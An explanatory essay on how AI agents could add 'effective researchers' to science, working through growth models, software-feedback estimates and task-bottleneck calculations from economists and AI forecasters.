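# Automated research and the effective number of researchers: consequences for science and for dual-use risk

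## What counts as an effective researcher

Automated research is the use of AI systems to do work that scientists would otherwise do, such as reading the literature, proposing ideas, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. Most of these systems are AI agents, which are language models that use tools to pursue a goal, planning and carrying out many steps on their own. Training a scientist takes years, but running another copy of an agent requires only a computer with enough capacity, so people have begun to describe AI as a sudden addition to the world's supply of researchers.

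The argument built on this has three steps. First, automation adds research labour. Second, more research labour speeds up science, with medicine, materials and climate technology as the usual examples. Third, the same labour can do harm, because much of science is dual-use research, meaning that its results or methods can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. Knowing how a virus enters a cell helps people design vaccines and could also help someone design a weapon. Any of these steps could fail while the others hold. For instance, agents might do an enormous amount of work while drug development still had to wait for clinical trials.

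The whole analysis depends on the number of effective researchers, which is the number of average human researchers who would supply the same amount of research input. Converting machine work into an equivalent number of people is hard, and different conversions give very different answers.

### Where the claim comes from

The best-known version comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagined an AI model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on a task for days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and predicted that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed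 21st century".

Amodei's reasoning starts from the history of biology. A small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field, and most of them are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more, for three reasons. First, the same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Second, many came late. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Third, most don't depend on one another, so many groups could pursue them at once. He offers this as a guess. Its weakness is that discoveries that "could have been made" earlier look obvious only in hindsight, and nobody has a list of the equally promising ideas that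 would have led nowhere.

Amodei himself named five things that limit what more intelligence can do:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- missing data, as in particle physics, where theories are plentiful and accelerator results scarce
- the intrinsic complexity of some systems, which makes them unpredictable for anyone
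- human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's habits
- physical laws

Economists would call most of these bottlenecks, meaning research tasks that others depend on and that limit overall progress if they do not speed up too. Amodei expects clever agents to find ways round some of them over time, for example by replacing animal experiments with work on cells. Even so, he is very sceptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year.

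In January 2026 he used the same image to warn of danger. In his second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that such a country of geniuses may pose "the single most serious national security threat" in a century (Fortune, 2026). He expected it within a year or two, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

### Counting researchers by what they cost

Economists' standard method for counting researchers comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which divides spending on research and development by a wage. The result is the number of people that money could hire if all of it went to salaries.

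Clancy's short review for the OECD, also titled *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, gives a worked example. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year. It has 1,000 effective researchers. In 2000 it spends $80 million and a scientist earns $80,000, so it still has 1,000. If only half the money in each year goes on salaries and the rest on instruments, materials and the like, the industry employs 500 scientists but still has 1,000 effective researchers.

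Bloom and colleagues prefer spending to a headcount because a laboratory that hires less able people will pay them less, so they count for less. They divide spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, rather than by scientists' wages. They acknowledge that this average may shift as more people go to college, but the results were similar when they used GDP per person instead. By their measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s.

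The method works tolerably for people but badly for AI agents. If a laboratory pays $20 million a year for computing time to run agents, and the relevant wage in its country is $200,000, the formula counts 100 additional effective researchers, whether the agents do the work of ten people or ten thousand. If the price of computing then halves and the laboratory buys the same amount, the count drops to 50, although the agents do the same work as before. A person's wage bears some relation to what they contribute, whereas the price of an agent depends on the cost of chips and electricity and on competition between suppliers. Expressing AI's contribution as a number of people therefore requires a different conversion.

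### Copies, hours and output

"Thousands of added researchers" can mean the number of copies of an agent running at once, the hours they work, or output equal to that of thousands of people. These numbers can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

A materials company employs 100 researchers, who together deliver 50 confirmed results a month. It buys enough computing time to run 1,000 copies of an AI agent 24 hours a day. If it counts each copy as one researcher, it has added 1,000 researchers. If it counts eight hours of running time by one agent as an agent-workday, the unit OpenAI uses to report its own agents' work, it gains 3,000 agent-workdays every day. This unit measures activity, not useful output. If the company also multiplies by ten because the agents read and write ten times as fast as people, it can claim 30,000.

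Many runs fail and many copies pursue the same idea, but the agents still propose thousands of new materials a month. The company's furnaces and instruments can test only 100 of them, and half of those pass. That makes 50 extra confirmed results a month, the same number that 100 people used to deliver. The limit here is validation, which means testing whether a proposed result is true, by proof, experiment or clinical trial. Doubling the number of copies would double the number of proposed materials but not the number of confirmed results.

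*AgentRxiv* (2025) describes a milder case from a real experiment, in which automated laboratories made up of AI agents wrote research papers while trying to raise a model's accuracy. A single laboratory, writing one paper after another, reached 78.2% after 40 papers. Three laboratories working in parallel wrote 120 papers at about three times the cost and reached 79.8%. They got to each milestone sooner, but they sometimes ran nearly the same experiments because none could see the others' unfinished work. The result shows that tripling the number of papers need not come close to tripling progress. However, it comes from one early system, and a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of the number of new ideas, since the last few points may be the hardest.

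Parallelizability is the extent to which research can be split among many workers at once and usefully recombined. Economists can represent it in the ideas production function, the equation in growth economics that links research inputs to the rate of technological progress, by raising the number of researchers S to a power λ (lambda). If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow of ideas. If λ is 0.75, doubling them multiplies the flow by about 1.7, and a hundredfold increase multiplies it by about 32. Bloom and colleagues use 1 as their main case and 0.75 as a check, and note that there is no consensus on the right value. They also expect duplicated work to reduce the gains more when the number of researchers jumps within a year than when it climbs over decades, and automation would cause a jump.

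However, some of what looks like duplication among human researchers is really a decline in average talent. When a country doubles its researchers, the newcomers are on average less gifted than those who were already there, whereas copies of an AI agent do not get worse as their number grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), cite an estimate that this decline explains about half of the apparent effect, which would put λ for AI closer to 1. But identical copies may be more likely than people to have the same idea.

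The large numbers in circulation measure different things. Amodei's "millions" refers to copies, with speed as a separate multiplier. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate work supplied. They divide the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) that one leading AI developer's computers could process in a day by the number that corresponds to a researcher's day of work. They conclude that one developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. This holds only once AI systems reach expert level in AI research at a running cost like today's, and the estimate does not cover how much those millions would discover.

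Output can also far exceed the other two numbers, but an equivalence in output applies only to the task on which it was measured. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has produced more than 200 million predicted structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 300 billion hours of research to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, many times the number of researchers alive. Biology did not speed up by a similar factor, because predicting structures is one task among many and, as MacAskill and Moorhouse point out, a predicted structure does not settle how a protein behaves.

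### How many people do this work now

Whether a few thousand extra researchers is a lot depends on how many there already are. The narrowest comparison group is the staff of the leading AI companies, which Chan and colleagues estimate at thousands of people.

The wider AI talent pool consists of people who can develop AI systems, as distinct from all scientists and from people who only use AI. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that the United States had about 519,000 such workers as of March 2026. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to identify job advertisements for building AI, then multiplied the share of such advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. This method assumes that AI development jobs make up the same share of employment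 as of advertisements, but their share of advertisements may well be higher when the field is growing fast. The count includes project managers who contribute directly to development. The choice of definition affects the estimate far more than these details do, since the centre's older approach, which counted whole occupations, would give a figure of nearly 28 million.

*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, gives a worldwide figure of about 1.6 million people, based on public professional profiles. This figure is broader than the talent pool because it includes "AI-literate" people in non-technical roles, as well as software and data specialists who don't build advanced AI. In Germany, just over 17,000 of the people counted, about one in seven, are AI researchers or engineers. A language model sorted the profiles and agreed with human judges on 80% of a 100-profile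 test set. Coverage of China is poor, which is a serious gap.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts people by what they have produced, such as research, data collections or new models. It lists 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States, 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, and roughly 523,000 in total across the 21 countries in its chart. China is again missing. The German figure is nearly three times Interface's count of researchers and engineers, so the second digit of any of these numbers is unreliable. The sources support only a rough estimate of a few hundred thousand people outside China who do technical work on AI itself.

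MacAskill and Moorhouse use a figure of roughly ten million researchers worldwide across all fields, from a study of how many people do research and development. Five thousand added researchers, measured by output, would be comparable to the research staff of a leading AI company. They would add about 1% to the American AI development workforce and about 0.05% to the world's researchers.

### AI research and the other sciences

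Those bases differ in kind as well as size. AI research means work on AI systems, such as improving training methods and data or finding cheaper ways to run a model. Chan and colleagues expect it to be automated before most other work because nearly all of it happens on computers, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own workflows. An agent can change a piece of training code, run it and see whether the model improved, whereas an agent that proposes a drug has to wait for someone to make and test it.

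Automating AI research could nonetheless enlarge the research workforce in every other field. If agents find a way to run a model at a tenth of the cost, the same computers can run ten times as many copies, and their owner can assign some of those copies to chemistry. Chan and colleagues calculate that once AI research is fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand its automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Better general models could also help scientists build specialised tools faster, and Amodei gives successors to AlphaFold as one example.

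It is uncertain how much of the gain in AI research would carry over to other sciences. Recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on quick, checkable feedback: a model makes an attempt, learns whether it worked and tries again. In biology, the feedback may have to come from experiments that are slower, noisier and more expensive, so agents could become very good at improving AI but improve much less at biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest speed-ups in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development. Computers that can run the equivalent of a million machine learning researchers would therefore not necessarily provide a million effective researchers in cell biology.

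The same authors still think it likely that advanced AI would bring a century of technological progress, including new weapons, in under a decade. Amodei's forecast for biology is about as fast, but he expects feedback from AI research to matter less. He assumes that AI will probably help build more powerful AI, but that this will affect other sciences less than one might imagine, because factors other than intelligence will by then limit the rate of progress.

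## Growth models that link more researchers to faster progress

Amodei offered his compressed century as a guess. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the ideas production function to calculate a similar speed-up. Their result depends on two exponents, which economists have estimated from the history of human research, and on a forecast of how fast AI's research labour will grow.

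### The equation term by term

MacAskill and Moorhouse write the function as:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. Economists usually measure it as total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its quantities of labour and capital do not explain. S is the number of effective researchers. The constant α covers whatever else affects research productivity, such as the quality of institutions. The exponent λ again stands for duplicated effort, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

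Suppose the number of researchers rises tenfold overnight. Technology would at first advance ten times as fast if λ is 1, 5.6 times as fast if λ is 0.75, and about 3.2 times as fast if λ is 0.5. Advancing ten times as fast would take about 22 times as many researchers if λ is 0.75, and 100 times as many if λ is 0.5.

These multiples hold only at the start, before ideas get harder to find. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, the main estimate for the American economy, each doubling of the technology level cuts a researcher's contribution to growth by a factor of 8.6. A tenfold rise in the number of researchers would raise technology growth from 1.3% a year to 13%. If the number of researchers then stayed fixed, growth would halve within about two and a half years and return to 1.3% after about 22 years, with technology at roughly twice its starting level. A single large addition of researchers, human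 or artificial, therefore speeds up progress only temporarily. For progress to stay fast, the number of researchers has to keep multiplying, and in the long run technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of that number.

### Whether ideas really get harder to find

Older growth models did not include such fading. As Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira recount in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024), Paul Romer's 1990 model in effect set β to zero, so a constant number of researchers could sustain growth forever. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that this did not fit American history, because the number of researchers had risen throughout the twentieth century while growth had stayed near 2% a year.

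Bloom and colleagues later quantified the objection. They define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. That doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, so each researcher contributes about an eighteenth as much to it. They also found rising effort and falling productivity across a range of industries, products and firms. For the whole American economy, they estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The second value is lower because duplication then accounts for part of the decline in productivity.

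The 18-fold figure shows that the same result now takes far more people, but not why. One alternative explanation is that larger economies make more kinds of product and spread their researchers across them. Almeida and colleagues report this from Ang and Madsen's work on 26 countries between 1870 and 2010. Klüppel and Knott tried to measure directly how hard ideas are to find, and got a β of about zero or slightly below. They agree that aggregate research productivity has fallen, but suspect the cause is badly organised research, with companies leaving too much of it to universities. If they are right, extra researchers would have a more lasting effect than Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply, as long as the new researchers' work was not badly organised too. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the less favourable values, a λ of 0.75 and a β of 2.4.

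### From steady growth to a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they use 4% in their calculations. They say the effective number of researchers rose roughly 20-fold between 1930 and 2020 while technology advanced at a steady rate. They describe the 20-fold rise as worldwide, although Bloom and colleagues' series is for the United States. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents, 4% annual growth in researchers produces 1.25% annual growth in technology. At that rate, the level of technology rises by a factor of about three and a half in a century.

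MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human research labour. The price of running a model at a given level of performance had been falling about tenfold a year, which they treat as a tenfold gain in efficiency. The computing power available for inference (running trained models rather than training new ones) had been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these allow 25 times as many copies of an equally capable model each year, which they compare with 4% annual growth in human research labour.

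That ratio makes the gap look larger than it is, because it divides one yearly percentage by another. AI labour growing 25-fold a year doubles in about two and a half months, whereas human research effort growing 4% a year takes nearly 18 years. Measured by doubling time, AI labour is growing about 80 times as fast. That is still an enormous gap, and the rest of the argument does not depend on which ratio is used.

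Fast growth in AI labour makes little difference to total research effort while AI does only a small part of the work. Once AI contributes as much as all human researchers, its growth rate largely determines the growth rate of the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades and could reach it well within one. If AI systems could do the full range of cognitive research work and currently did 1% as much of it as people do, 25-fold annual growth would bring them to a quarter of the human amount after one year and about six times the human amount after two.

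Fitting a century of progress into a decade requires technology to advance at ten times its usual pace. With λ at 0.75, that takes about 21.5 times as many researchers on the first day. Ideas then get harder to find ten times as fast, so the number of researchers must grow by 40% a year instead of the usual 4% to maintain the pace. Over ten years, that growth multiplies the number by about 29. Combined with the initial jump, this is a rise of about 620-fold. If the growth is smooth, with no jump at the start, the number of effective researchers must roughly double every year.

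Even their conservative scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI research does not feed back on itself, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Under the equation, that growth makes the level of technology about 50 times higher, which is more than 300 years of progress at the usual rate.

The margin is so wide that modest errors in the growth rates hardly matter. The exponents are a more serious weakness, because economists estimated them from decades in which research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and the calculation applies them to a ten-million-fold increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a variant, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers stop helping sooner because the remaining work must be done in sequence. In that variant, the same increase gives only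 slightly more than a tenfold speed-up, even if ideas never get harder to find.

Almeida and colleagues used the same family of equations and reached the opposite conclusion. They calibrated their models on American data and simulated AI that makes researchers more productive, increases their effective number or helps them build on earlier ideas. They found explosive growth, which they define as the world economy growing by 30% a year or more, only under particular and perhaps unlikely combinations of parameter values. However, they excluded artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work, as science fiction. MacAskill and Moorhouse start their decade with AI at roughly that level, so much of the disagreement is about whether AI can replace researchers or only assist them.

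### Inputs that have moved since 2025

Two sources from 2026 collect newer estimates for several of the inputs: *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, by Tadepalli.

| Input | MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed to train a model to a given performance | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 3- to 6-fold a year (Genewein and colleagues) |
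| Price of running a model at a given performance | Falls about 10-fold a year | Falls 5- to 13-fold a year (Genewein and colleagues) |
| Part of that price fall due to better software | No separate figure | About 3.2-fold a year (Tadepalli) |
| Length of task that the best models can complete | Doubles about every 7 months | Doubles every 131 days since 2023 (Tadepalli) |

The task lengths come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It measures how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. If that length grows faster, AI could match human research effort sooner, though most of METR's tasks are in software.

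The third row lowers the resulting growth rate. Prices fall partly because chips get cheaper and suppliers compete, so treating the whole fall as an efficiency gain and then multiplying by hardware growth counts some of the improvement twice. With software gains of 3.2-fold and hardware growth of 2.5-fold, the number of AI researchers would grow about eightfold a year instead of 25-fold. Tadepalli's lowest efficiency estimate, about 1.1-fold a year, would reduce the total to about 2.7-fold. That still exceeds the yearly doubling required for a century of progress in a decade, as long as the chip supply keeps growing at its recent pace for ten years.

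### AI research that produces more AI researchers

All of this growth so far could come from human engineers and new chips. In a stronger version of the argument, AI systems improve AI software, which lets the same computers run more or better AI systems, and these improve the software again. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask whether this loop could speed up indefinitely without new hardware.

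In a deliberately simple model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough improvements to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, those two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers then running need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress keeps slowing.

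Suppose the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. Ideas still get harder to find, but two researchers write three papers in a month and a half, and the next doubling takes less than five weeks. In the model, efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Physical limits would prevent that, though nobody knows how far above the first such systems those limits lie. Whether doublings speed up or slow down depends on whether each needs less or more than twice as much research as the one before.

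Eth and Davidson express this as a number r, which is how many times software performance doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. In the ideas production function, r is λ divided by β. Bloom and colleagues' main estimate for the American economy as a whole gives an r of about 0.3, far below the threshold. The case for a runaway loop therefore depends on software being much easier to improve than technology in general.

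The evidence on r comes from fields where researchers have tracked how much computing a fixed task requires. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. Eth and Davidson adjust upwards, perhaps twofold for improvements made after a model's main training and perhaps twofold again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure, to reach a best guess of 1 to 4. The adjustments are judgements, and without them several of the estimates are close enough to 1 that the true value could be above or below it.

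A larger doubt is that people made those past improvements while their computing power was growing quickly, which let them run more and larger experiments every year. A loop on fixed hardware would lack that help. Eth and Davidson answer that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that researchers can often predict a large model's behaviour from small ones. They accept that fixed hardware could still lower r significantly.

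Progress could be fast at first even if it later slowed. If the first doubling of AI software took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year. If r were 3 instead, each doubling would take 63% as long as the previous one, so the second would take 19 days and the fifth less than five.

### Why efficiency gains act like population growth

Using a single number r assumes that better AI systems and more numerous ones are interchangeable. The standard ideas production function makes the same assumption about people, since enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli illustrates the problem using the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The function implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The same doubt applies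 to any count of effective researchers that adds up copies of a mediocre model.

Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing does on the tasks AI can already do. The number of human researchers and the stock of computers stay fixed.

Efficiency gains act like population growth because they let the same computers run more automated researchers. In the ideas production function, a constant number of researchers cannot sustain exponential progress because each idea they find makes the next one harder to find. Human research has offset this rising difficulty by adding people, but an automated laboratory with fixed hardware can add researchers only by reducing the computation each one needs.

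A gain in capability alone does not add workers. Suppose a laboratory's computers can run the equivalent of 1,000 researchers, and a new model can do 90% of research tasks where the old one could do 60%. The laboratory still has the equivalent of 1,000 automated researchers, now spread over more tasks. It gets a one-time benefit because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks. Efficiency gains alone cannot sustain acceleration either, because the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough, and the slower of the two limits the pace.

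Tadepalli compares the growth of efficiency and of capability with the growth of research input, which mostly means staff at the leading laboratories. Since late 2022 that staff has grown about 2.4-fold a year, far faster than the 4% that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for researchers in general. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of efficiency growth to staff growth is 1.07, just above the threshold of 1. The corresponding ratio for capability is 3.45, which Tadepalli derives from METR's task lengths and an assumption about how research work divides between short and long tasks.

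Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only reflect the spread of published evidence and the model leaves out the computing that experiments need. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, which is a firmer result. The outcome depends most on how fast AI gets cheaper to run, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

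### Research or ordinary work

Epoch AI's estimates of r support the feedback argument, but Epoch AI also published one of the main replies to it. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* starts from American growth between 1988 and 2022, when output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year. Company-funded research contributed about 0.2 percentage points of that and publicly funded research about the same, so research explains roughly a fifth of the growth. About half came from giving workers more equipment and buildings, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. The country also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. If AI can replace workers, most of the economic gain should come from the jobs where most of the wages are.

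This challenges both MacAskill and Moorhouse's emphasis and the numbers in their equation. The estimates they take from Bloom and colleagues attribute all growth in total factor productivity to research. Epoch AI calls that assumption unsupported, and by its figures research accounts for about half of this growth. The one-fifth share is probably too low, however, because this kind of accounting attributes the entire benefit of new equipment to investment, even when nobody would have bought the equipment without the research behind it.

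Epoch AI also doubts that research will be automated early. Its staff judged that six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done with abstract reasoning alone. The others need hands, instruments or long coordination with colleagues, and AI that could do all of them could do most other jobs too. This argument is good for medicine but weaker for AI research, where almost all the work happens on computers. For AI research, Epoch objects that progress also requires experiments, and it expects this requirement to stop a software-only loop of AI improving AI before long.

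None of this contradicts the link between more researchers and faster progress. Epoch AI agrees that a technology able to automate all research, and used for nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual economic growth. But it claims that using the same technology across the whole economy would add more, and that science would benefit mainly through cheaper equipment and infrastructure.

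Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, leaves out the link between more researchers and faster progress. It multiplies the share of tasks that AI is likely to affect by the average saving on each, which gives a rise in total factor productivity of no more than 0.66% over ten years. That is about half of what MacAskill and Moorhouse treat as one ordinary year's progress. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl point out in *AI in Science* (2026) that Acemoglu excludes any change to the process of science because large advances of that sort "do not seem likely within the 10-year time frame". The low figure is therefore not evidence against AI speeding up research, because the calculation assumes no speedup. Agrawal and colleagues contrast this estimate with a thought experiment by Charles Jones, in which growth reaches perhaps 10% a year if AI takes over innovation. Jones's later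 work on tasks that hold progress back is more cautious.

Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post named after Acemoglu's paper, objects that if large gains from science arrived in years 10 to 15, a ten-year forecast would be misleading even if it were literally correct. Acemoglu's decade ends in about 2034, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's begins only when AI research effort matches that of people, which they would not be surprised to see in the 2040s, so the two periods may not overlap.

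## Models of bottlenecks that hold progress back

The ideas production function treats research labour as a single quantity, but a thousand extra literature reviews cannot stand in for a clinical trial. Models of bottlenecks therefore divide research into tasks that depend on one another. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers one that can describe any field from cancer drugs to software. (He is not the Charles Jones who challenged Romer's growth model.)

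### Benjamin Jones's task model

In this model, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the tasks depend on one another. Equation 8 of the paper combines the three:

growth rate of Z = ζ × Z^(φ−1) × D ÷ [γ × (μ/M)^(θ/(θ−1)) + (1−γ) × (w/H)^(θ/(θ−1))]^((θ−1)/θ)

- Z is the outcome that people want to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer.
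- D is the research budget.
- γ (gamma) is the share of tasks that machines do. People do the rest.
- μ (mu) is the price of a unit of machine input and M is the machines' average productivity, so μ/M is the cost of one unit of finished machine work.
- w is the researchers' wage and H their productivity, so w/H is the cost of one unit of finished human work.
- θ (theta) is the dependence between tasks. It is always below zero here, and a more negative value means stronger dependence.
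- ζ (zeta) is a constant, and φ (phi) captures whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises.

The speed of progress is the budget divided by an average cost of doing the tasks. If the tasks must be done in fixed proportions, this is the ordinary average. If the proportions can vary, a laboratory can partly make up for doing fewer expensive tasks by doing more cheap ones, for example by running extra simulations to choose its experiments better. Cheap tasks then lower the average more than they would under fixed proportions.

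Suppose machines and people both initially cost one dollar per unit of finished work, and θ is −1. The exponent inside the brackets is then ½ and the one outside is 2, so the calculation takes the square root of each cost, averages the roots weighted by share of tasks, and squares the result. At the start this gives 1.

Suppose AI now becomes 100 times cheaper at half the tasks. Its cost falls to 0.01, which has a square root of 0.1. The average of 0.1 and 1 is 0.55, and the square of that is 0.3025, so the same budget buys about 3.3 times as much progress. If AI did its half at no cost, the average would be 0.5 and its square 0.25, so improvement at those tasks can make progress at most four times as fast. If AI does 90% of the tasks at the same reduced cost, the average is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.19, which makes progress about 28 times as fast, and the limit rises to 100 times.

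The ceilings are this high because the laboratory reallocates its budget. Once half the tasks cost nothing, it spends the whole budget on the other half and can do twice as much of each remaining task. Jones (2026), in the talk *AI in Research & Development* to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gave a ceiling of 2 for what sounds like the same case. He took the harmonic mean of the outputs, which is how tasks combine when θ is −1, and kept the budget allocation unchanged.

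Here are the speed-ups for several values of θ, again starting from equal costs:

| Dependence between tasks | Half the tasks, 100 times cheaper | Half the tasks, free | 90% of tasks, 100 times cheaper | 90% of tasks, free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions | 2.0 | 2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| θ = −1 | 3.3 | 4 | 28 | 100 |
| θ = −0.64 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 35 | 365 |
| θ = −0.2 | 6.5 | 64 | 52 | 1,000,000 |

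### Why coverage matters more than brilliance

At θ = −1, an AI that does half the tasks a million times more cheaply speeds up progress only 3.99 times. The speedup is 4.7 times for an AI that does 60% of the tasks 100 times more cheaply, and 6.8 times for one that does 90% of them ten times more cheaply. Once the AI's tasks cost almost nothing, nearly all the money goes on the tasks it can't do, so making its own tasks even cheaper saves very little, and taking over another human task saves much more.

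This advantage depends on θ. Brilliance is worth a great deal in fields where tasks depend on one another only weakly. In the bottom row of the table, which represents such a field, making half the tasks free instead of 100 times cheaper raises the speed-up from 6.5 to 64.

Assuming equal costs is convenient but unrealistic, so Jones also uses rough real-world values, in which machines of all kinds do half the tasks and account for a third of the spending, with θ again at −1. If all those machines became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third goes on microscopes, buildings and materials. If AI does half of the machine tasks, infinite intelligence would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

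If machines took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do and were infinitely good at everything they did, progress could be up to four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could be up to 225 times as fast. They would need to take over slightly more than half for a tenfold speed-up, which is how Jones defines transformative AI. To reach that speed-up without being infinitely good, machines would have to become roughly 100 times more productive if they took over 60% of the human tasks, and about ten times more productive if they took over 80%. Jones applies this to Amodei's country of geniuses, arguing that millions of geniuses in a data centre will not bring a tenfold speed-up to a field if more than half of its human tasks cannot be done on a computer.

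He expects pure mathematics and software design to score well on this measure, since nearly all the work is thinking, and drug development and particle physics to score badly. Epoch AI judges that six of a medical scientist's 14 tasks need only abstract reasoning. If all 14 tasks count equally and start at the same cost, the ceiling at θ = −1 is about 3. AI research is harder to place because it happens on computers, but its experiments use a lot of computing power. Machine learning researchers named this as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

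A high test score does not show that AI can take over a task. Jones points out that a test score adds up the right answers, so 98% is excellent, but a rocket with 2% of its parts faulty may not fly. Either the AI has to be more reliable than a good test score requires, or someone has to check its work, which adds another task.

Even a small speed-up would matter a lot over time. Jones calculates that if productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

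### How strong the dependence is, and whether ceilings stay put

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. However, the study measured how different people's contributions combine, while Jones applies the result to how tasks combine when machines do some of them. He suggests estimating θ more directly by varying how well individual tasks are done and measuring the effect on the outcome.

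He also argues from history. The number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades, while productivity across the economy has roughly tripled. Statistical software does in seconds what would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not obviously sped up tenfold. Such cases are good evidence against the idea that one extremely productive input can make up for limits in all the others, but much weaker evidence for any particular θ. If a machine covers 10% of the tasks, the ceiling is 1.2 at θ = −1 and 1.9 at θ = −0.2, and nobody could tell those apart from the history of economics.

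Tadepalli uses a similar model in which tasks depend less tightly on one another. Converted to Jones's terms, its baseline θ is about −0.64, and the plausible range runs from fixed proportions to about −0.2. For an AI that does 90% of the tasks, that range gives ceilings from 10 to nearly a million, so the ceilings are a poor basis for forecasts unless someone can measure θ in the relevant field. The gains from a 100-fold cost reduction vary much less, from about 9 to 52.

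Jones's calculations also hold coverage fixed, or change it once. If AI keeps taking over tasks, the ceiling keeps rising. In Tadepalli's calibration, each time the length of task that models can complete doubles, AI automates about 60% of the research work still left to people. Each doubling of cumulative research then raises the ceiling about 11-fold. If efficiency also improves enough, progress can accelerate even when people always keep some of the tasks.

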